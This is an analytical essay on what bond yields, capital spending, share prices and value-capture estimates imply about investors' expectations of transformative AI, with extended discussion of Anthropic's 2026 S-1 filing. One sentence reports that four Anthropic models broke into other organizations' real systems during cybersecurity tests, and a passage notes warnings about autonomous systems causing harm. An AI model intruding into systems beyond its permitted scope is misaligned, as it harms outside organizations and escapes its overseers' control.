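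Yields had moved differently in a similar sell-off three weeks earlier. On October 15 the ten-year yield fell 0.09 percentage points to 5.10 percent, although two high inflation reports would normally have raised it. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributes the drop to fears about AI. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) describes October's buying of government bonds as panic by investors fleeing AI shares, and reports that worry about higher central bank rates was pushing yields up again by mid-November. That worry could have hidden an effect of AI in early November, and panic could have exaggerated one in October, so two sell-offs are too few to establish how much AI affects yields.

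### How yields move when laboratories release models

Deficits and inflation affect bond yields all the time. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to separate their effects from those of AI by studying many dates on which news about AI arrived. There is no obvious reason why deficits and inflation would push yields in the same direction whenever a laboratory releases a model.

Their first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), covered 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when AI models were released. US government bond yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around these dates, and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In a simple model based on the formula above, a fall in yields means investors expect less growth, or think extinction and limitless wealth less likely, or both. Andrews and Farboodi therefore suggested that new AI models might have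 made investors more pessimistic about growth.

The July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Bond yields still fall, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The fall begins 10 to 15 trading days before the release and lasts about six weeks. News may have leaked, since some outsiders test models before the public gets them.

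Andrews and Farboodi tested how often chance would produce such a result by drawing 5,000 sets of fake release dates, with the same number of dates in each year as in the real data. The evidence against chance was suggestive but not overwhelming. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates matched the real result about 4 percent of the time using 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13 percent of the time using 30.

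They also separated good news about AI progress from bad news, using forecasts from the site Metaculus of when a general AI system will first meet a list of requirements, including robotic abilities. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only in the 17 cases where the forecast moved earlier. Random dates showed falls as large as those only 0.7 percent of the time over the shorter period and 4 percent over the longer one. A second test, which compares the releases with yields from other periods, gives weaker results, with a figure of 12 percent for the longer period.

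The findings hold up fairly well. They don't depend on any single release, which was a concern because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. They also hold after controlling for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news. But the result is no longer statistically significant if Andrews and Farboodi drop certain sets of two or three dates. The size of the forecast change is also related to the size of the yield change over 15 days but not over 30.

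Oddly, yields did not rise when forecasts moved later. One reason may be that the supposedly bad news was still fairly good. Metaculus users' separate estimate of the chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

Dividing the releases in this way made the original interpretation much harder to accept. If yields fell because investors expected lower growth, they would have expected less growth just when AI was advancing faster. With γ at 2, this interpretation also implies that each release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, and all 30 together by almost 1.5 points, which is most of normal US growth. Over the same years, investors were paying ever higher prices for AI companies.

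Extinction and limitless wealth can't be the whole explanation either. If investors had only changed their minds about the chance that money becomes useless, the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds with the same maturity would have changed by the same proportion. But ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones, at least at long maturities. Andrews and Farboodi now treat lower expected growth as one of several possible interpretations, and write that they can't distinguish between them with their data. They still conclude that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because the releases seem to affect bonds that have no direct connection with AI.

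### Why good news about AI might lower yields

The interest-rate test assumes that the people who buy safe bonds share in the growth. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, drops that assumption in a model summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his main case, AGI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year, but the safe real interest rate falls almost to zero. The extra return investors require for holding shares rises from 6 to more than 20 percent.

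In the model, AI moves income from workers to people who own risky assets. People who rely on wages and hold safe bonds may become poorer while the economy booms, so they save more beforehand and accept a lower return. This reverses the test, because expecting AI then lowers bond rates instead of raising them. A 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth for everyone raises the rate on the ten-year bond discussed earlier from 3.0 to 4.0 percent, while a 10 percent chance that AI leaves the bond's buyers a quarter poorer than today lowers it from 3.0 to 2.4 percent.

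Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection and reply that prices depend mostly on wealthy people, so even if only a small elite gained, its wish to spend early would push interest rates up. They also doubt that an economy could grow by 30 percent a year without benefiting nearly everyone. The first argument holds only if the future winners know who they are and can borrow against their gains now. An engineer with shares in a successful laboratory might meet both conditions, but the founder of a company that doesn't exist yet cannot, and neither can a shareholder who doesn't know which laboratory will win.

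Maresca had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025). In that model, each household's share of the automated labor depends on how rich it is when transformative AI arrives, so people race to acquire wealth beforehand and interest rates rise substantially. Both models describe machines that take over human work, but they differ on who will own the machines. We can therefore infer little about the chance of AGI from a bond yield unless we already know how investors expect its gains to be divided.

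Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, argues that AI could lower bond yields without making anyone poorer. Wealthy households save a larger share of their income than others. If AI makes them wealthier still, they will save more and put some of the money into safe bonds, which pushes yields down. Lower interest rates then help support high prices for AI shares.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron think the explanation is that faster growth would bring the US government more tax revenue, which would make its debt safer, so lenders would accept a lower yield. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate that if AI raised growth by 2 percentage points a year, US government debt would be about 65 percent of yearly output after thirty years instead of about 120 percent. They estimate that this could lower yields by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage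 points.

Andrews and Farboodi tested this using the price of insurance against a US government default. If releases made the debt safer, that insurance should have become cheaper, but its price hardly changed apart from some movement well before the release dates. Corporate bond yields fell along with the government's, although AI needn't have made those companies safer. This is moderately strong evidence against the fiscal explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because good news about AI might have made many companies safer too.

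Daniel Björkegren compared releases of open-weight and closed AI models. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the finished model, so anyone with enough chips can run it, while developers of closed models keep those numbers secret and sell access. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found that yields fell around closed releases, as in their own results, but rose around open ones.

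His result fits Maresca's 2026 model quite well. Profits from a closed model go to its owners, while an open model is more likely to lower prices for everyone, so bond buyers might fear closed models and welcome open ones. But there were few open models in this period, mainly from Meta and DeepSeek, so one or two unrelated events could account for the difference between open and closed models. Andrews and Farboodi's results stayed similar when they added those two companies to their own list.

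### What capital spending implies

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at the investment firm Point72, infer beliefs from companies' capital spending. Spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to about $380 billion in 2025. The Wachters put it at $755 billion for 2026, based mostly on the companies' own forecasts, and estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027. They then ask how much more productive AI must have become for this spending to break even.

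In their model, a company wants capital in proportion to its productivity, so if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor x, the sector wants x times as much equipment. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 was just enough to replace it, the sector owned about $620 billion of equipment. Its spending over the four years from 2024 to 2027 then has three parts, in billions of dollars:

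- 155 to replace what wears out in the first year
- 620 · (x − 1) to expand to the new size
- 3 · 155 · x to replace what wears out of the larger stock in the other three years

These add up to 1,085x − 465. Wachter and Wachter's spending figures for the four years total $2,452 billion, so x is about 2.7.

On this reasoning, managers are behaving as if AI had made the sector 2.7 times as productive. Because the sector was only about 3 percent of the economy at the start, this adds just 5 percent to US output by 2030, though that is still far more than most estimates based on counting the tasks AI can do. Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50 percent chance.

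| Further jumps by 2030 | Chance | AI sector's share of output | Output added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% |

Only the first row comes from the spending data. The bottom two rows depend entirely on the 50 percent chance, which Wachter and Wachter chose because it represents the greatest uncertainty. In this model, managers who expected nothing after the first jump would have spent the same amount between 2024 and 2027. The table is therefore evidence that companies expect large gains from AI, but not that they expect anything close to a singularity.

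Even the factor of 2.7 depends on money that companies had not yet spent when Wachter and Wachter calculated it. Their figures for 2026 and 2027 make up three quarters of the $2,452 billion. If spending in 2027 only matched the forecast for 2026, x would be about 2.4. But some of the spending in 2022 went on warehouses and offices, so the sector may have started out smaller than $620 billion, which would make x larger.

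The main objection is that managers can be wrong, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge. Their method shows what conditions would have to hold for the spending to make sense, so investors can't cite the spending as independent evidence that those conditions hold. The same reasoning would have implied a huge rise in the value of cables if applied to telecoms companies in 1999, because managers relied on a greatly exaggerated figure for internet traffic. Wachter and Wachter write that if the AI boom doesn't materialize, the construction will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

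Managers could also be overspending without being wrong about the technology, since rivals may be building for the same customers. Wachter and Wachter repeat their calculation for each company separately and get factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. They take this to show that the implied jump is large even if each company expects to be the only survivor. But Oracle might expect to win customers from Amazon, which would raise its sales without raising the sector's productivity. And managers who share Sundar Pichai's fear of spending too little may build capacity even if they expect it to lose money.

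### What share prices add

Share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields because they depend on expected profits as well as on interest rates. If transformative AI raised both, share prices could rise or fall. Chow and colleagues therefore prefer bonds as a guide to when investors expect transformative AI to arrive.

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate how likely further jumps are after 2030. In May 2026 the S&P 500 had a dividend yield of 1.06 percent. They add a 5 percent premium for risk to the 30-year real yield of 2.7 percent, which gives a discount rate of about 8 percent. If dividends grow at a steady rate, that rate equals the discount rate minus the dividend yield, or about 7 percent a year after inflation. In their model, the AI sector grows that fast in the long run if each year has a 4 percent chance of another 2.7-fold jump.

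The 4 percent depends on the premium, which nobody can observe. With a premium of 3 percent, the implied growth is 4.6 percent and the yearly chance of a jump is about 2.7 percent. The calculation also leaves out share buybacks, through which US companies pay shareholders large sums on top of dividends. Including them would lower the implied growth further. The growth formula assumes that the market is fairly priced, so it can't show whether there is a bubble.

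Their results for interest rates are more useful. With risk aversion of 3, the possibility of further jumps raises the safe rate by only about half a percentage point, even in an economy where AI dominates output. The extra return investors require on shares rises by about 3 points. If that is right, investors could expect very fast long-run growth without bond yields rising much.

### Whether AI share prices and bond yields fit together

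The hypothetical company from the previous section, priced at $1 trillion, allows a direct comparison of the share and bond markets. If the people who buy its shares also buy bonds, each of its break-even probabilities has implications for the ten-year real yield.

If transformative AI would make investors twice as rich, they must see a 25 percent chance of it to justify the price of AI shares, and that chance should raise the ten-year real yield by about 2 percentage points. If it would leave their wealth unchanged, a 6 percent chance justifies the price, and the yield shouldn't change. If it would make them 25 percent poorer, a 3 percent chance is enough, and the yield should fall by about 0.2 points. High AI share prices and unremarkable bond yields are therefore compatible unless investors bought the shares because they expect a boom that enriches almost everyone, including themselves.

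The rise in real yields since 2022 could partly reflect that belief. But even if AI accounted for the whole 1.3-point rise, it would be less than the 2 points that the boom case requires, and deficits and company borrowing probably explain much of it. The falls in yields around model releases are also evidence against expectations of a general boom. They fit better with investors valuing both safe bonds and AI shares as protection against displacement. If so, however, AI companies' shares should have risen on good news about AI, and Andrews and Farboodi found no systematic movement in Nvidia or the S&P 500 around the releases. A moderate gain in Nvidia would be hard to detect, though, because its shares are so volatile.

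A simpler explanation doesn't involve transformative AI. Investors may think that AI companies will earn enormous profits, largely by replacing workers and older software, while the economy as a whole grows a little faster than before. AI shares would then be expensive and bond yields close to normal. This explanation needs no unusual assumptions about who buys bonds. It doesn't explain why yields would fall when Metaculus users come to expect AI sooner, but the statistical evidence for that pattern is too weak to rule the explanation out.

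Bond and share prices could also imply different forecasts because one of the two markets is mispriced. Pension funds and foreign central banks buy long-term government bonds for reasons that have little to do with AI, and many buyers of AI shares never look at bonds. An investor who was sure that a general boom was coming could bet on higher real rates. But the bet might take ten years to pay off, and if it succeeded because everyone had become rich, she would have less need for the winnings.

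## Whether today's shareholders would receive the gains

The break-even probabilities so far rest on the assumption that shareholders would receive the payoff, which is premise 5. Value capture is the share of a technology's benefits that goes to its owners rather than to customers, workers, later entrants or the state. Judging by history, it is usually small. Farming, for example, became far more productive in the twentieth century, but most of the gain went to people who bought food, and neither farmers nor equipment makers earned unusually high profits from it.

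### How little innovators usually keep

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated value capture for US business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. Suppose a product costs $100 to make and sells for $100, and an inventor finds a way to make it for $60. In his model the new price is

price = new cost + α × (old cost − new cost)

where α (alpha) is the share of the saving that the inventor keeps. If innovators kept much of what they saved, profit margins should have risen noticeably when productivity grew fast. They rose only slightly, which implies an α of about 7 percent. The product would therefore sell for $62.80, and the inventor would keep $2.80 of the $40 saved. Nordhaus also assumes that this share shrinks by 20 percent a year as patents expire and rivals copy the idea, so after ten years the inventor keeps about 38 cents. Over the whole life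 of an innovation, he finds that innovators keep 2.2 percent of the gain to society, with a range of 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

These numbers leave out the normal return on money invested in research, so they don't mean that innovators earn almost nothing. Nordhaus also had to assume the rate at which profits fade, because his attempts to estimate it gave impossible results. And individual cases vary widely from the average, with drug companies keeping far more than farmers do.

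Even so, the estimate is a useful check on AI forecasts. Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that making all cognitive labor free might add about $20 trillion a year to world output. If innovators kept 2.2 percent of that, the whole AI industry would earn about $440 billion a year above a normal return. The hypothetical company in the earlier example would need $750 billion a year in profits to be worth $15 trillion.

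Nordhaus applied the same reasoning to the internet boom. He imagined that computing, software and communications made up 5 percent of the economy and that their productivity suddenly grew by 15 percent a year. If the owners kept most of the gain, their companies' value would rise by $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise in such shares between 1995 and 2000. (He gives the owners' share as 90 percent in one place and half in another.) If they kept 7 percent, the rise would be only $410 billion. A later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005), attributes the bubble to a mistake like that of an alchemist who hopes to get rich by making gold and forgets that plentiful gold would be cheap.

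### Prices that fall toward the cost of computing

If customers see little difference between laboratories' models, each laboratory can win business by undercutting the others, until the price approaches the cost of running a model. A laboratory may accept a price that never recovers its training costs, because it has already spent that money.

AI prices have fallen. 张's *生存还是毁灭？* summarizes a Deutsche Bank report, which finds that AI of comparable quality has become about 13 times cheaper each year for three years. Landymore reports that many business customers have set spending limits or begun to use cheaper Chinese models for some of their work. One company had reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in one month. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, thinks AI could become a commodity. She notes that Anthropic spent over $3 billion on marketing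 in the first half of 2026, almost a fifth of its revenue.

But the cost of producing each answer has fallen too, so margins are better evidence than prices. *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written by ChatGPT-6, puts Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit at 8 percent of revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an adjusted margin of 11 percent for the third quarter, though it may be calculated differently. Competition has not yet stopped Anthropic from earning more than its models cost to develop and run.

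Keeping that margin requires constant spending. Anthropic used about $9.7 billion of computing for model research and development in the first half of the year, equal to 60 percent of its revenue. If rivals or open-weight developers match each new model within six months, Anthropic can charge a premium for it for at most six months. Its revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, more slowly than before, and Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models compared badly with OpenAI's. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that stricter Western rules could let rivals in less regulated regions innovate and expand faster.

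### Newcomers with artificial researchers

Few people know how to build a leading model, which helps protect today's laboratories from competition. AI that does AI research would weaken this protection. A founder with enough money and chips could pay to use a model that has the expertise she lacks, perhaps one from a company she wants to compete with. The established laboratories could keep their best models private, but they would lose the revenue from selling access to them.

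Someone might also steal a model outright. According to Hetzscholdt, Anthropic delayed training one frontier model by more than a month while it improved its defenses against theft. The delay was expensive, so Anthropic's managers presumably took the danger seriously.

The later the payoff comes, the more time newcomers have to displace today's leader. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that a newcomer displaces the leading company, the leader has a 60 percent chance of still leading after ten years. At 10 percent a year, its chance is 35 percent. The winner might not keep its gains for long either. Nordhaus recalls that the online toy shop eToys looked like a great idea until the established chain Toys "R" Us copied it, and that both eventually went bankrupt.

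### A smaller slice for existing shares

A company can reach the value its shareholders hoped for while each of them owns less of it. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its flotation and still had $131 billion, but he puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Garfinkle puts them at $567 billion. Such totals depend on how one counts capacity that Anthropic may choose not to use.

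Suppose a laboratory worth $1.5 trillion has to raise $500 billion by selling new shares. Existing shareholders then own 75 percent of it. If its value falls to $750 billion before the sale, they keep only 60 percent. Selling shares at a fair price doesn't itself make existing shareholders poorer, because the company receives the cash. But anyone who values today's shares by assuming a $15 trillion payoff must subtract the part that will belong to later buyers.

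Convertible notes have already shifted some of Anthropic's gains from shareholders to noteholders. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which Hetzscholdt attributes $72.4 billion to notes and related contracts whose value rose with the company's. The $72.4 billion was not a cash expense, but it roughly measures how much of the company's rise in value went to noteholders instead of shareholders. Mowshowitz writes that the notes have in effect already become shares, so a loss on this scale is unlikely to recur.

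### Promises to share a windfall

Some AI laboratories have promised part of any enormous gain to parties other than their investors. When OpenAI created a company for outside investors in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised the rest to the nonprofit that controlled it. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, even if the stake would otherwise have been worth $10 billion. Such a cap rules out the extreme returns that could justify investing on a small chance of AGI.

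OpenAI dropped the caps when it reorganized in October 2025, and its investors now hold ordinary shares. OpenAI's nonprofit holds 26 percent of the stock and can appoint the whole board, according to Porcaro's *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (2026). The nonprofit also received a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. Investors would therefore still share some of any very large gains with the nonprofit, though much less than under the caps.

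Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, could once have lost access to the technology it had paid for if OpenAI built AGI. Microsoft's license excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had built it. An October 2025 agreement gave that decision to an independent panel of experts and extended Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. But OpenAI would still stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026 the companies removed that condition too. The payments now run until 2030 regardless of technological progress, up to a fixed total, and Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive.

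Under a newer arrangement, Hetzscholdt reports, Anthropic has put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add up to 2 percent of the enlarged total each time the share price rises by another 50 percent from the offer price. A tenfold rise would pass five of these milestones, so other shareholders would give up at most about 10 percent of the company. A hundredfold rise would pass eleven, and they would give up at most about 20 percent. They could lose far more to competition.

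Anthropic's managers also have more freedom than most to put other goals ahead of profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, explains that it is a public benefit corporation and must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An independent trust elects most of the directors, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the general vote. Neither the trust's special share nor the founders' carries any right to profits. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may pay less for the shares because of the company's public benefit status. They have a reason to, since Anthropic admits that it may delay or abandon profitable models for safety reasons.

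### Taxes and seizure by the state

At the present US federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, shareholders keep 79 cents of each dollar of profit. At 50 percent they would keep 50 cents, more than a third less. Governments would have the most reason to raise the rate in the future that AI shareholders are betting on. Governments rely heavily on taxing wages, and if AI took over most paid work, they would lose that revenue at the same time as many voters lost their incomes. AI profits would be the obvious source of money for the transfers in Chen's model.

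A government could also take over a laboratory. Porcaro explains that the US Constitution allows the government to seize almost any property if it pays "just compensation". The simplest way to take over a company would be to buy every share at the market price. Shareholders would then miss any later increase in the company's value. If the share price reflected a one-in-three chance of success on the day of the seizure, they would receive roughly a third of the eventual payoff.

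But Anthropic's structure might offer the government a cheaper way to take control. The trust's share and the founders' share together control the company, and neither has a claim on its profits. Porcaro argues that the government might seize just those two shares for far less than the whole company is worth. Ordinary shareholders would still own their shares, but officials would decide how to run the business. The shareholders could sue, though Porcaro thinks their case might be surprisingly weak because the company was never obliged to maximize their returns. He acknowledges that courts might reject this novel approach and that engineers might leave.

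Porcaro thinks Anthropic's filing may leave out the risk of nationalization, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, lists it among the political risks that stood out in the filing. No government has tried to seize a leading laboratory, and an attempt still seems unlikely in the near future.

The US government has already used milder powers against Anthropic. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses. By June the Department of War had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other suppliers, and the government had imposed an export control on Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company expects its views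 on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". So far Anthropic has lost customers because of the government's measures, but its shareholders still own the company.

### Losing control, and the role of money after AGI

Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan also quotes its warning that autonomous systems might cause large-scale harm without human involvement. Victims of a smaller catastrophe could sue, and Anthropic thinks the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage. Shareholders could then lose their whole stake.

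The same risk exists on an everyday scale. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four of Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects such incidents to hurt shareholders through lawsuits, stricter rules, higher security costs and lost trust.

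Property rights could also fail even if everyone survives. A share is worth something only if courts can make the company honor it. If a small group used AI to escape the control of courts and governments, it could ignore other shareholders. Anthropic warns that AI could concentrate power and wealth enough to "destabilize the geopolitical order".

OpenAI warned its early investors even more directly. In the agreement they signed, it advised them to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Money might matter less because everyone had plenty, or because a new political order no longer enforced existing claims to wealth. Either would reduce what a shareholder could gain, but only the second would be a disaster for her.

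Such warnings are weak evidence of how likely the dangers are. Companies have legal reasons to list every danger, because investors may sue over one they left out. Anthropic's list runs to almost 70,000 words, more than four times the length of Meta's when it went public. Mowshowitz, who takes extinction risk very seriously, thinks Anthropic plays the danger down. Chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate is a more direct sign of what people at the company believe. According to Nolan, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

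### The case that owners would keep most of the gains

None of this rules out a company as valuable as the one Eric Schmidt imagines. People who expect such a company can argue that Nordhaus's average comes from inventions that rivals had time to copy.

If AI improves itself, a lead might grow instead of fading. Two laboratories might follow the same path, with one always six months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is always 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. But if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 19 percent less time than the one before, as in the earlier example with β at 0.7, the leader's AI is about 6.5 times as capable as its rival's by its tenth doubling. The gap is larger because the leader's capability has doubled almost three times in the last six months.

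Anthropic appears to believe in something like this. According to Mowshowitz, its core business plan is to "close the loop" of AI research, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. But a laboratory that is behind can learn from the leader's products and hire its staff, so it doesn't have to repeat every step at the same speed. The two laboratories' changing fortunes in 2026 also suggest that neither has a compounding lead yet. And a large lead in capability earns money only if customers need the better model, and many office tasks may not require it.

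Scarce chips and power could keep prices high even without a single leader. A laboratory that is using all its chips has no reason to cut its price, because it couldn't serve the extra customers. The Deutsche Bank report found that the cost of renting an AI chip for a year had risen by about a third over the past year, even as the price of AI of a given quality fell. Since ChatGPT's release, shares in chip companies have risen almost sevenfold, while software shares have risen only about 80 percent.

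However, much of the value of this scarcity goes to sellers of chips and power. Anthropic has agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, and some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, according to Garfinkle and Mills. Such contracts may turn out to be cheap if chips stay scarce, and Anthropic would gain. But if chips become plentiful, it must keep paying the old price while rivals undercut it.

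Owners' largest possible gain would come from labor's share of income. Nordhaus's data come from decades in which workers kept most of what the economy earned. If capital's share of world income rose from 40 to 80 percent, owners would gain about $44 trillion a year at today's output, a hundred times the $440 billion that his average implies. One would expect this from Korinek's formula if machines fully replace workers.

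But those owners need not be today's shareholders. Suppose anyone can spend $1 trillion to build a set of machines that replaces workers. New investors will keep building sets until each earns only a normal return, say 8 percent, or $80 billion a year, which goes to whoever paid for that set. Owners of capital as a whole could then receive most of the world's income while existing AI shares earned only a normal return. To earn more, today's shareholders need their companies to own assets that newcomers can't build or copy. Deutsche Bank's list of such assets includes private data, licenses in regulated industries, loyal customers, machinery and land. AI laboratories own some of these, but many belong to hospitals, banks, utilities and other companies not usually considered AI investments.

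### What partial capture does to the break-even probability

The table recalculates the break-even probability for the invented $1 trillion company if its present shareholders receive only part of the $15 trillion payoff.

| Share of the payoff that present shareholders keep | Investors twice as rich | Investors as rich as now | Investors 25% poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 6% | 3% |
| Half | 60% | 12% | 6% |
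| A tenth | No chance is high enough | 84% | 38% |
| A fiftieth | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

If today's shareholders keep half the payoff, the break-even probability roughly doubles, assuming investors' wealth doesn't change. If they keep a tenth, it rises about fifteenfold, because the payoff is then worth only $1.1 trillion today. If they keep a fiftieth, their shares would be worth less in a transformed economy than in an ordinary one.

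Nordhaus's percentages don't belong in this table because they are shares of the gain to society, while $15 trillion is an assumed value for one company. If an investor reached that figure after allowing for competition and taxes, subtracting them again would count them twice. If the investor instead added up the wages that AI could replace, the figure doesn't yet account for either.

Several moderate losses can have a large combined effect. Suppose price competition halves the payoff, there is a 60 percent chance that no newcomer displaces the company, new share sales leave present owners with 75 percent, and higher taxes take a fifth of what remains. On average, present owners keep 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 18 percent, of the original payoff. If their wealth is otherwise unchanged, the break-even probability rises from 6 to 37 percent. Two investors who both see a one-in-four chance of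 transformative AI arriving within ten years could therefore disagree about whether the shares are very cheap or much too expensive.

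## What a real path to AGI would mean for data centers, lenders and other companies

Even if AI does everything optimists expect, many of the people who paid for it could lose money. A lender can lose money if the borrower runs out of cash a year before AGI arrives. Others may own the wrong generation of chips, or shares in a company whose product AI has made nearly free.

### Spending, commitments and debt

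Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion for the full year, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Their free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year before. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

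These companies have also promised to spend a great deal more through purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy servers, power or buildings later. These commitments stay off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers. At the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion of them, plus $152 billion in other obligations and leases that had not yet begun. The $924 billion equals more than four years of its current capital spending, though some of it may be for energy or for goods that Alphabet will resell. The big buyers count their commitments differently (Sean 2026, *Purchase Commitments, Explained*), so adding up their figures doesn't give a reliable total.

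Leases let a company use a data center that other people have paid for. Meta owns 20 percent of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that are together expected to cost $41 billion. It will put in about $8 billion and start renting the buildings in 2028 and 2029. Its partners and their lenders have to provide the other $33 billion, and they will receive no rent until the leases start.

The Chinese investment bank CICC estimates in *AI的金融时刻* (2026) that AI capital spending will need about $3.5 trillion of outside money over five years. It expects $1.5 trillion to come from bonds with good credit ratings, $1.1 trillion from private funds, and most of the rest from new shares, riskier loans and securities backed by data center income. At least $2.1 trillion of the total would be debt, not counting any loans by the private funds.

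Large technology companies have already begun borrowing more. In 2026 they raised about ten times as much by selling highly rated bonds as in an average year between 2020 and 2024, according to 赵颖's *美国AI资本豪赌，押上的是美元的命运* (2026). Alphabet also sold $85 billion of new shares in June, its first such sale since it went public in 2004. Over about a week around the start of November, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle disclosed plans to raise another $131 billion, including an $80 billion credit line for Amazon (ServerNews, *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры*, 2026).

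The largest companies are still unlikely to have trouble repaying their debt when it comes due. Many of their bonds run for 10 to 30 years, and CICC expects only about $28 billion of the big cloud companies' bonds to mature each year between 2027 and 2032. The risk is greater for small cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and for projects with no other business to support them.

### Why timing matters more for lenders

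A lender can earn at most the agreed interest, so unlike a shareholder, she can't make up for frequent losses with a rare, enormous gain. Suppose she makes a one-year loan at 8 percent when government bonds pay 5 percent, and would recover half of what she is owed after a default. A 5.6 percent chance of default would then lower her average return to that of the bonds. AGI wouldn't raise the agreed interest, so it would help her only if it brought the borrower cash before the loan fell due.

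To see what this means for a data center, imagine a small cloud company that buys $100 million of chips with a five-year life. It uses $20 million of its own money and borrows $80 million at 8 percent. If AI stays ordinary, the chips earn $28 million after running costs in the first year, then $24 million, $20 million, $16 million and $12 million as newer chips appear. All of this goes to the lender, and whatever the company still owes falls due at the end of the third year. Each year

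new debt = old debt × 1.08 − income

so the company owes $58.4 million after one year, $39.1 million after two and $22.2 million after three. The chips still have $28 million to earn, but the company doesn't have $22.2 million in cash, so it must borrow again. If it can do so at 8 percent, it repays everything by the end of year five and has $3.4 million left of its original $20 million. If the new lender wants 20 percent, the company ends up $0.8 million short and defaults. The chips and their customers are the same in both cases.

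If transformative AI arrives late in year 3, just before the loan is due, and quadruples what the chips earn in their last two years, the company pays off its debt and keeps $88 million, and the lender still gets her 8 percent.

A delay of a few months could make the owner miss the gains from transformative AI. Say the company can't refinance, and the lender seizes the chips and sells them for $20 million. If transformative AI arrives three months later, the buyer collects the roughly $100 million the chips earn over two years.

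| Arrival of transformative AI | Lender | Original owner gets back, from $20 million | Who gains from the new demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late in year 3 | Repaid with interest | $88 million | Original owner |
| Three months after a failed refinancing | Loses $2.2 million | Nothing | Buyer of the seized chips |
| Year 8, after refinancing at 8% | Repaid with interest | $3.4 million | Owners of newer chips |
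| Never, after refinancing at 8% | Repaid with interest | $3.4 million | Nobody |

A payoff in year 8 doesn't help the owner of these chips, because they wore out in year 5. A shareholder in a laboratory who doesn't need the money soon is much better off. At a discount rate of 8 percent, moving her payoff from year 3 to year 8 lowers its present value by about a third, assuming the laboratory survives that long. If the laboratory has borrowed heavily or promised to buy computing that it can't yet pay for, it faces the same deadlines as the cloud company.

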